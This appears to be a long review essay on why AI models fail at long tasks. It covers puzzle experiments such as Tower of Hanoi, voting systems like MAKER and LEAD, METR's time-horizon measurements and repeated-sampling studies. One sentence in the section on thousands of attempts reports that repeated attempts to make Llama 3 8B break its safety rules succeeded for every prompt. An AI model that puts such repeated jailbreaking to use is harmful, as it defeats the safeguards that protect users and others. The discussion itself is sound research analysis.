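Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks. The solver must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A short, well-known rule gives the next move from any position along the way.

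In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The solutions are short, but when the boat is small, the solver has to work out whom to separate and when, and many natural moves don't lead to a solution.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With ten disks, it typically made about 100 correct moves before its first error. On River Crossing with three actors and three agents, which takes only 11 moves, it made its first error at about the fourth move. The number of moves was therefore a poor predictor of which puzzle the model would fail. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few examples. If so, the River Crossing moves were less routine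 for the model than the Hanoi moves.

Within each puzzle, accuracy eventually fell to zero, at around eight disks for Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a limit on reasoning. They then put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. That result seems to me to count against their interpretation, at least for this puzzle, because the method should have helped if the models had been failing for lack of a plan.

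Another observation supports the same conclusion. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it had gotten past move 100 with 10. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the entire shortest 10-disk solution, so the early moves were no harder.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that the models may have run out of space. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk solution. Lawsen conceded that most of the failures came well before this limit, and argued that the models were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the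 list too long.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a good answer because a model that stops at move 40 to save space leaves an incomplete list but makes no illegal move. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling on, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles.

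Small errors could still accumulate, since a model can be imprecise even when its output is not random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this on a ten-disk version, with the disks randomly relabelled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of requested moves increased, roughly following the curve expected from small accumulating errors.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve, and had marked the models wrong for failing them. They later restricted the analysis to five pairs or fewer and pointed out that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

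Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The hardest cases were much shorter puzzles, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and every actor stays beside the right agent throughout. A boat for three forces the solver to split pairs up, and far fewer sequences work. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the puzzles for a boat of two, where the earlier models had failed.

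In the other test, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Several models wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. A correct program is decent evidence that a model has the plan, wherever it got it, but it doesn't test execution, because the computer carries out the steps. Running a program is still the sensible choice for anyone who needs the solution.

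### A million moves without an error

If small slips cause the collapse, dividing the work and checking each piece should remove it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few Hanoi moves at a time, with each batch starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, but nothing checked its moves, and the prompts did not supply a strategy.

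*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended thinking. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The next call started from that position. No call included the rest of the history, so a long context could not build up and old mistakes could not influence new answers.

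MAKER checks each move by voting. It keeps asking the same question until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and that all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

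1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is this number raised to the power s.

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting is almost zero. Accepting a move only once it leads by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error on a given step about a thousand times less likely, so the task can be about a thousand times as long. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s ln s.

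The pieces have to be small because two long answers seldom match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that a model with 99% accuracy per move would need more than 10,000 times as much computation if each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one.

The researchers required a lead of three votes, and the run finished without an error. Voting works only if the mistakes vary, so they also discarded answers that were badly formatted or very long. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

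Sinha and colleagues had tried majority voting on the running sum and gained very little from it. Voting probably helped MAKER more because its votes came from a model given only the current position, while theirs all came from a model given the same long history.

Meyerson and colleagues say that MAKER also depends on having the strategy from the start. They distinguish insight from execution, tested only execution, and leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into such small steps. Voting cannot produce a plan that the model almost never generates.

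MAKER's success also doesn't prove that a single unbroken run must fail. Liao (2026) argues that it must in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, using a theorem that a model's advantage in favour of the right conclusion decays exponentially along any single chain. Long reasoning would therefore have to be broken into segments. The proof assumes that every step shrinks the difference between a correct and an incorrect path by at least a fixed proportion. Exponential decay follows directly from that assumption, but Liao does not derive the assumption, and the result applies to real models only if they satisfy it.

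### Steps that voting cannot repair

If the right answer comes up less than half the time and the wrong answers agree, more voting makes the result worse. By the voting formula, at 40% accuracy, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it only 2% of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. Red and blue checkers sit in a row on opposite sides of one empty space, and the solver has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the best strategy in the prompt and asked the model for one move per call, as MAKER did.

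On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was fairly even across steps and always below 8%. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. The errors were usually copying mistakes. When the row contained a long block of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Different models made errors on different steps, so the difficulty depended at least partly on the model.

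LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, restores a little context when answers disagree. The system first collects several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before. The system discards predictions that contradict moves it has already made and takes a vote among the rest.

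This works because a model may get a hard step right if it starts a few moves earlier. GPT-5.2 got the worst step of one puzzle right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two or three moves earlier. Correct recent moves in the context seem to help, just as incorrect ones hurt in the running sum. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

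| Model and puzzle | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 of each colour | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one. A few bad steps in the shorter puzzle mattered more than the 33 extra moves in the longer one. LEAD uses many more tokens than voting alone, about 7 million compared with 1.5 million for o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle.

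Copying a row of letters requires no insight and looks routine, but it was not routine for o4-mini. An experiment can therefore add steps that look equally easy even though a few are very hard for a particular model, and averaging over all steps would hide those few.

### Why errors can rise during a run while the fitted hazard falls

In the running sum, errors became more frequent as the run went on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the same for AI agents on long tasks, where average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. But the curves fitted to METR's results have a hazard rate that falls as tasks get longer. These findings are compatible because the first two track accuracy within a run, while METR's results compare tasks of different lengths.

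METR's curve compares different tasks, and mixing easy and hard tasks will lower the fitted hazard regardless of what happens within each run. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows something similar in chains built from known parts. It tested agents on short segments that used software interfaces, then on chains of the same segments. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments. If failures were independent, it should have completed about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%.

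Across models, about 84% of two-segment chains and 74% of 20-segment chains succeeded. This implies a failure rate of about 8% per segment for the first two segments and 0.7% for each later one. The rate could fall this way without the agents becoming more careful. An agent that can handle the early segments of a software environment can usually handle the later ones, so failures cluster in the environments it finds difficult. Part of the gap also comes from the grading, because chains did not have to earn every intermediate mark that the separate segments did.

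The two findings also differ in which runs they include. Accuracy per step usually includes runs that have already gone wrong, whereas a hazard rate includes only those that have not yet failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs in which an agent that had just made an unusual tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to make another.

The same paper describes a simple model of this. At each step, a sound run picks up an error with probability q. A run with an error recovers with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise carries on with the error. The chance that an error ends in failure is then b/(b + r), so over a long run the hazard is roughly

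q × b / (b + r)

With q at 1% and b and r both at 10%, the failure rate is 0.5% per step. Raising r to 90% cuts it to 0.1%, so the run lasts about five times as long, although the agent slips just as often. Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error, but it would lower r and so could shorten real runs.

How often a model fails at a step depends on the total length of the task as well as the step's position. In Zhao's chains of arithmetic, Qwen3-8B failed in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. These figures count only runs in which every earlier step was right, so self-conditioning can't explain the difference. Only the number of remaining steps differed, much as with Claude's 12 disks. Similarly, a second model failed in steps 25 to 30 in 1.6% of runs with 48 steps and 7.2% of runs with 96.

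### Newer models and real work

The figures of fifteen turns, eight disks and 2,176 additions come from 2025 models, several generations behind the current ones, so they don't show the limits of what AI can do now. The general pattern has lasted longer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and describes a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi once the solution gets long enough.

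*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models from this autumn on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 working through the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through the coding tool Codex. But later stages have to fit everything that came before, so the steps are probably not equally easy, and the decline cannot be attributed to length alone.

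Dividing work also helps outside puzzles. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested leading models on long software tasks, with the models frequently summarizing their progress. Performance did not collapse even when the models took at most one action before starting a fresh context. The state of a software task is harder to write down than a list of disks, but the models still passed on enough information for the next action.

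The controlled experiments show that length alone can make a model fail, but they supply the plan, which removes the other possible cause, so they don't establish how often length causes failures in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues made a rough attempt to find out by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

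They acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. In one of the WebShop failures, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Its earlier failures may have led it to repeat itself, or it may never have had a better idea of where to look.

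## AI agents on tasks timed with skilled people

METR tests AI agents on software tasks that skilled people have also attempted. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than adding up numbers or moving disks between pegs. The agent gets no plan, so it may fail because it makes a slip or because it lacks an idea it needs.

### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The paper is a later version of the one that supplied Ord's data, and its 170 tasks come from three collections. The shortest are 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 tasks, most of them from HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight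 hours each.

One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another task, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. It generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asked them to finish as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

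METR calculates a task's human completion time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. One very slow person affects this less than they would affect an ordinary average. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a scoring program decides whether each run succeeded. METR fits a curve to the results with two adjustable numbers per agent, h and β. If a task takes people t hours, the agent's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are

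(h / t)^β

The agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds two-thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and one-third of the time on tasks twice as long. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

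This method gave an estimated 50% horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

### What goes into an hour

The curve describes each task only by t, the time it took people. That time includes reading the instructions, learning unfamiliar code, carrying out routine steps, looking for ideas, and following some that lead nowhere. Two tasks with the same t have the same place on the scale, however people spent the time.

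The mixture can vary a lot from person to person. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the regular maintainers took to fix the same issues in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes might take a contractor three hours. Presumably contractors spend most of the extra time learning what the maintainers already know. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

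The RE-Bench problems have no fixed endpoint, because the solver aims for the highest possible score. METR counts a run as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. Their eight-hour rating therefore reflects the time allotted. An engineer might reach that score through many small improvements or one very good idea, and the rating would be the same.

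An hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps for an AI agent either. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece. This is a problem for any model that treats each human minute as one more chance for the agent to fail, as Ord's half-life model does.

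### People who never find the idea

The people METR hired succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single steps, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR left the failed attempts out of its averages.

This matters most when a task needs an idea. Suppose that an idea takes 40 hours to find on average, that the chance of finding it is the same in every hour, and that people stop after eight hours. The share who find it in time is

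1 − e^(−8/40) ≈ 18%

The people counted take 3.9 hours on average, or 2.8 hours by the geometric mean that METR uses, because the calculation leaves out anyone who needed more than eight hours. A task that would take people 40 hours is therefore recorded on the scale as a three-hour task.

More generally, if the idea takes μ hours on average and people stop after c hours, the ordinary average among those who succeed is

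μ − c / (e^(c/μ) − 1)

This is always less than half of c, however hard the idea is to find. The table gives some examples with an eight-hour limit.

| Average time to find the idea | Share of people who find it within 8 hours | Average time of those who do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 86% | 2.7 hours |
| 10 hours | 55% | 3.5 hours |
| 40 hours | 18% | 3.9 hours |
| 400 hours | 2% | 4.0 hours |

When an idea takes a hundred times as long to find, its recorded time rises by less than half. This bias is much smaller for routine work, because people's times vary less. If a ledger takes clerks seven hours, give or take half an hour, about 98% of them will finish within eight hours, and their average will still be close to seven. On this scale, the seven-hour ledger would then count as a longer task than the 400-hour idea.

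If the chance of finding the idea really is constant, researchers can solve the problem by dividing the total hours everyone spent, including the people who failed, by the number of successes. Out of 100 people facing the 40-hour idea, 18 succeed after about 70 hours in total, and the other 82 spend 656 hours without success. Dividing the total of about 726 hours by 18 gives about 40 hours.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%. A horizon of ten hours would become 13 to 15 hours. This is much less than the tenfold error in the example, perhaps because few of METR's tasks are so extreme. But no adjustment can recover the true length of a task that hardly anyone solved.

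The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task's recorded time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if METR had tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for the hardest tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

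METR often has no human times for its longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which were rated at eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Estimating is reasonable for routine work, where someone can list what has to be done, but it is harder for a task that needs an idea. Metcalfe and Wiebe's students, for example, could not tell in advance which insight puzzles they would solve. An expert who has seen the solution may underestimate how long the task takes, because the idea can look obvious afterwards.

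In the other direction, METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in an ordinary job, because the expert would start with much more context.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Human time predicts AI models' success quite well. In a simple regression by Kwa and colleagues, it accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But they also report that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. A suite that happens to contain easier tasks will raise every model's horizon, so they trust the trend more than any particular model's horizon.

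METR's January update suggests how much the choice of tasks can affect the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the revised tasks and random noise. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

To estimate difficulty separately from human time, Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI system an ability α and each task a difficulty θ. In their model, the logarithm of the system's odds of success is

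α − βθ

A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high θ, whether it takes people ten minutes or ten hours. Nguyen and Fithian split θ into three parts. One is a smooth curve that depends on human time, another is shared by closely related tasks, and the third belongs to the individual task. METR's curve amounts to assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and that nothing else affects it.

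The smooth curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction makes the most difference for systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes. The flat stretch may exist because people spend the extra minutes reading, typing and looking things up, which give an AI agent little trouble.

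Tasks also scatter around the curve. Nguyen and Fithian count human time as a strong predictor if the curve is at least about as steep as it would be if human time explained half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite passes this test overall, but a suite can pass even when factors other than human time account for nearly half of the variation.

When AI systems attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people, the figure would have been about 60%. Systems tend to either succeed or fail consistently at a particular task, and the time it takes people often doesn't predict which.

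Timing only the people who succeed would produce some of this scatter, because it groups a 40-hour idea with three-hour chores. Tricks that a model has learned from text, such as the colouring argument, would produce more.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α without converting them into hours. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's published chart, and closer to it than their own recalculated horizons were. METR's trend may therefore reflect growing ability accurately even where the hours on its axis are inaccurate.

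### Long videos and messy work

Outside software, METR found similar exponential growth in several domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A system that can do a day's programming may therefore fail at a task that takes a person a few minutes.

Questions about long videos were hardly harder for AI models than questions about short ones, so human time barely predicted difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR's own researchers doubted whether a time horizon was a sound measure for these questions. A person has to watch an hour-long video to answer a question about it, but the answer may depend on one scene. Every entry in a ledger, by contrast, affects the total. Extra length therefore makes a task harder only if it adds steps that the result depends on.

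Nguyen and Fithian also cite April 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues. It found that how long people take on a task poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, so videos may not be a rare exception.

Within software, Kwa and colleagues studied the effect of "messiness" by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that real work often has and test problems often lack. These include novelty, limited resources, and an environment that changes while the solver works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They seemed to struggle most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

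However, performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is good evidence that progress was not confined to the cleaner tasks, at least for models up to early 2025 and tasks that a program can score.

Novelty is the messiness feature closest to insight, but a combined score can't separate the extra difficulty due to novelty from that due to a limited budget or a changing environment.

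The way METR scores the work matters too. In later research, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when it is scored automatically. OpenAI found a similar gap, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The reason need not be length or insight, since a program can pass every test and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

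### Beyond 16 hours

By May 2026, the best models had become too capable for the suite to measure well, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

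On the January suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. This means roughly sevenfold growth in a year, and the interval gives a range of about fivefold to elevenfold.

Growth in the horizon doesn't tell us what the extra hours contain. Estimated human times are also least trustworthy where the time depends on finding an idea. (The update includes some tasks that call for judgement, on which models remain weaker than on coding.)

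Nguyen and Fithian pointed out that the nearly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time may not hold for longer tasks. The curve could flatten again or become steeper. Doubling the horizon from 16 hours to 32 may therefore take either more or less progress than doubling it from one hour to two.

### Chan's five hypotheses

In *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, Lawrence Chan drew on his experience at METR to list possible reasons for the decline. Developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed amount of computing power covers more of them. Chan sets this explanation aside and asks what about long tasks causes trouble for a model after training.

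His hypotheses don't all fit neatly under length or insight. The table gives the closest match for each.

| Why long tasks might be harder | Closest to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures accumulate over more steps | Length | Each extra step is another chance to slip |
| Long runs differ from the model's training, and its own errors mislead it | Length | The same step would be easier in a short, clean run |
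| Long tasks need specialised knowledge | Insight | Careful execution cannot make up for a method that the model doesn't know |
| Long tasks are less well defined and need judgement or taste | Mostly neither | The difficulty is often in knowing what a good result would be |
| Long tasks need better management of time and resources | Neither | The model may know how to do every part and still divide its effort badly |

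Chan is confident that accumulating random failures are part of the explanation. But he warns against treating human time as a count of equally risky agent steps. He points out that the fitted failure rate falls with task length, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also cause that. He adds that a simple version of the hypothesis can't explain why the same model has such different horizons in different domains.

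The second hypothesis in the table covers self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues demonstrated with their running sum. Chan suspects that simple versions of it will also fail, but that a more sophisticated version might explain a lot. Agents now work through runs of tens of millions of tokens, probably far longer than the tasks their developers trained them on.

METR's rule against easily divided tasks may have created part of the link between task length and specialised knowledge. According to Chan, many of the long tasks that remain are cryptography or machine learning problems that need practical know-how, which is hard to look up. He doubts that missing know-how explains the time-horizon results, because models seem to know these fields well, but he thinks it might explain much of the failure on long work elsewhere. Missing know-how is easier to fix than a missing insight, because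 someone already has the know-how.

Taste matters more as tasks get longer. A ten-line function is easy to specify and mark, but an eight-hour project involves design choices, and a month-long one may require conversations with the people who will use the result. METR's long tasks are still scored automatically, though they often involve building something elaborate or repeatedly improving an experiment. Choosing which experiment to run next can come close to insight, but choosing how to organise a program usually doesn't, because many answers would be acceptable.

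Chan thinks people often neglect time and resource management. A short script doesn't require much of it, but getting the best score from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment means deciding how much time and computing power to give each approach, and models are bad at judging how long their own work takes. They also tend to persist with approaches that are failing. This may be poor management, or they may have no other idea, like a person who keeps rearranging dominoes on the mutilated chessboard.

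One commenter added that long tasks require a solver to break a problem into subgoals. This planning takes no insight for the clerk's ledger but may take a lot for a proof, where choosing the right lemma can be most of the difficulty.

### What times and pass rates cannot separate

All five of Chan's hypotheses predict that agents will succeed less often on longer tasks, so the decline doesn't distinguish between them. Longer tasks in METR's suite also tend to be more specialised, need more judgement, and have human times that were estimated instead of measured. METR did not vary these features one at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did with the number of additions. Comparing tasks with the same messiness score helps a little, but removes only the differences the researchers thought to score. The data have no labels showing which steps are routine and which need insight.

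Kwa and colleagues think time horizons have grown mainly because models have become more reliable, adapt better to their mistakes, reason better and use tools more skilfully. Greater reliability would help most with long chains of routine steps, and better reasoning might help a model find ideas. METR's chart doesn't show whether a doubling of the time horizon came from fewer mistakes or more ideas.

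Failed human attempts might help to separate tasks with many easy steps from tasks that need insight. Someone who makes an unnoticed slip in routine work will usually hand in a wrong answer at about the time others hand in right ones, while someone who never finds the idea a task needs is more likely to run out of time or give up. METR recorded how long the attempts lasted, so a comparison is possible in principle, although about four attempts per task are too few to say much about any single task. The comparison would also sort the tasks by what people find hard, which may differ from what a model finds hard.

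## Repeated runs, hints and records of failure

An AI agent can attempt the same task many times with no memory of its earlier attempts, whereas a person remembers what they tried. Repeated runs should therefore help to separate failures caused by chance slips from failures caused by the lack of an ability that the task requires. Some runs should succeed in the first case, and every run should fail in the second.

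### Always, never or sometimes

If each run independently succeeds with probability s, all k runs succeed with probability s^k. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k, the same formula as for repeated attempts at an idea. Researchers call this second probability pass@k. It shows what an agent can do at its best, while the probability that all k runs succeed shows how far a user can rely on it. An agent with a 90% chance per run will almost certainly succeed at least once in six runs, but has only a 53% chance of succeeding in all six.

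METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to its 50% time horizon, but if it had a 50% chance of succeeding on each run of every task, it would be expected to have mixed results on 97% of them. So a 50% success rate at this length mostly reflects differences between tasks.

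The number of runs GPT-5 failed on a task doesn't reliably show whether it lacked an insight or slipped on a routine step. An agent that gets 99% of routine steps right will complete a 1,000-step task about 4 times in 100,000, so six runs will almost certainly all fail even though the agent knows how to do every step. If a task depends on an idea that the agent finds half the time, six runs will usually give mixed results, just as occasional slips would.

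Slips alone could also produce all three groups if the tasks differed enough in their number of steps. With 99% accuracy per step, a model will usually solve a task of 11 steps or fewer in all six runs, and will usually fail a task of more than 220 steps in all six. Tasks in between will usually give mixed results. But GPT-5's tasks all took people similar lengths of time, so they are unlikely to differ twentyfold in their number of steps. Its accuracy per step probably varied from task to task. The tasks it never solved may have needed an idea it lacked, or they may have contained routine-looking steps that it usually got wrong, like the rows of checkers that o4-mini miscopied.

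Six failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, since an agent with a 39% chance of success will fail six times in a row about 5% of the time. A problem with the test, such as a broken task or a token budget that is too small, could also make every run fail. METR therefore checks whether the model had enough tokens, and it sometimes has to fix tasks during an evaluation.

### Thousands of attempts

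In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models far more than six times per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, which uses real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. After only six attempts each, nearly all of these problems would have looked impossible for Gemma-2B.

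Even with 10,000 attempts at each problem, all eight models in the Pythia family failed to solve any of the programming problems. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training included less code. After 10,000 failures on a problem, a model's chance of success per attempt is unlikely to be above about 0.03%.

Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Unit tests can do this for code. On mathematics word problems without such a check, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers used majority voting or a separate scoring model to choose a single answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best over the same range. They counted a problem as covered if any attempt gave the right final answer, so some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

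Coverage grows more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but averaged over many problems, it often shrinks only as a power of that number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems. The chance of failure fell exponentially on each problem, but a few problems had such low chances of success that they dominated the average once the model had solved the rest.

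If the chances of success on a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts would therefore leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts would leave 1%. If every problem had a 50% chance of success instead, nine attempts would leave 0.2% unsolved.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) when the number of problems with a success chance near q is proportional to q^(b−1) for very small q. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. They also explained why repeated attempts to get Llama 3 8B to break its safety rules were an exception. The failure rate fell faster than any power law because every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts and there was no group of very hard cases.

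A power law therefore shows that problems differ greatly in difficulty, as they do in METR's suite, but not why the hardest ones are hard. A model that gets each routine step right 99% of the time would solve a 916-step problem about once in 10,000 attempts, which would look the same as a problem that needs an idea the model has once in 10,000 attempts.

### When wrong answers differ

Failed runs also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this to split a model's errors into two parts:

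error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error. A model that always answers B when the answer is C has only bias. Variance is the inconsistent part, which appears when repeated answers to the same question differ. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean variance's share of the total error.

The tests usually drew at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and covered science, general knowledge, software issues and AI safety. The share of error due to inconsistency between answers rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

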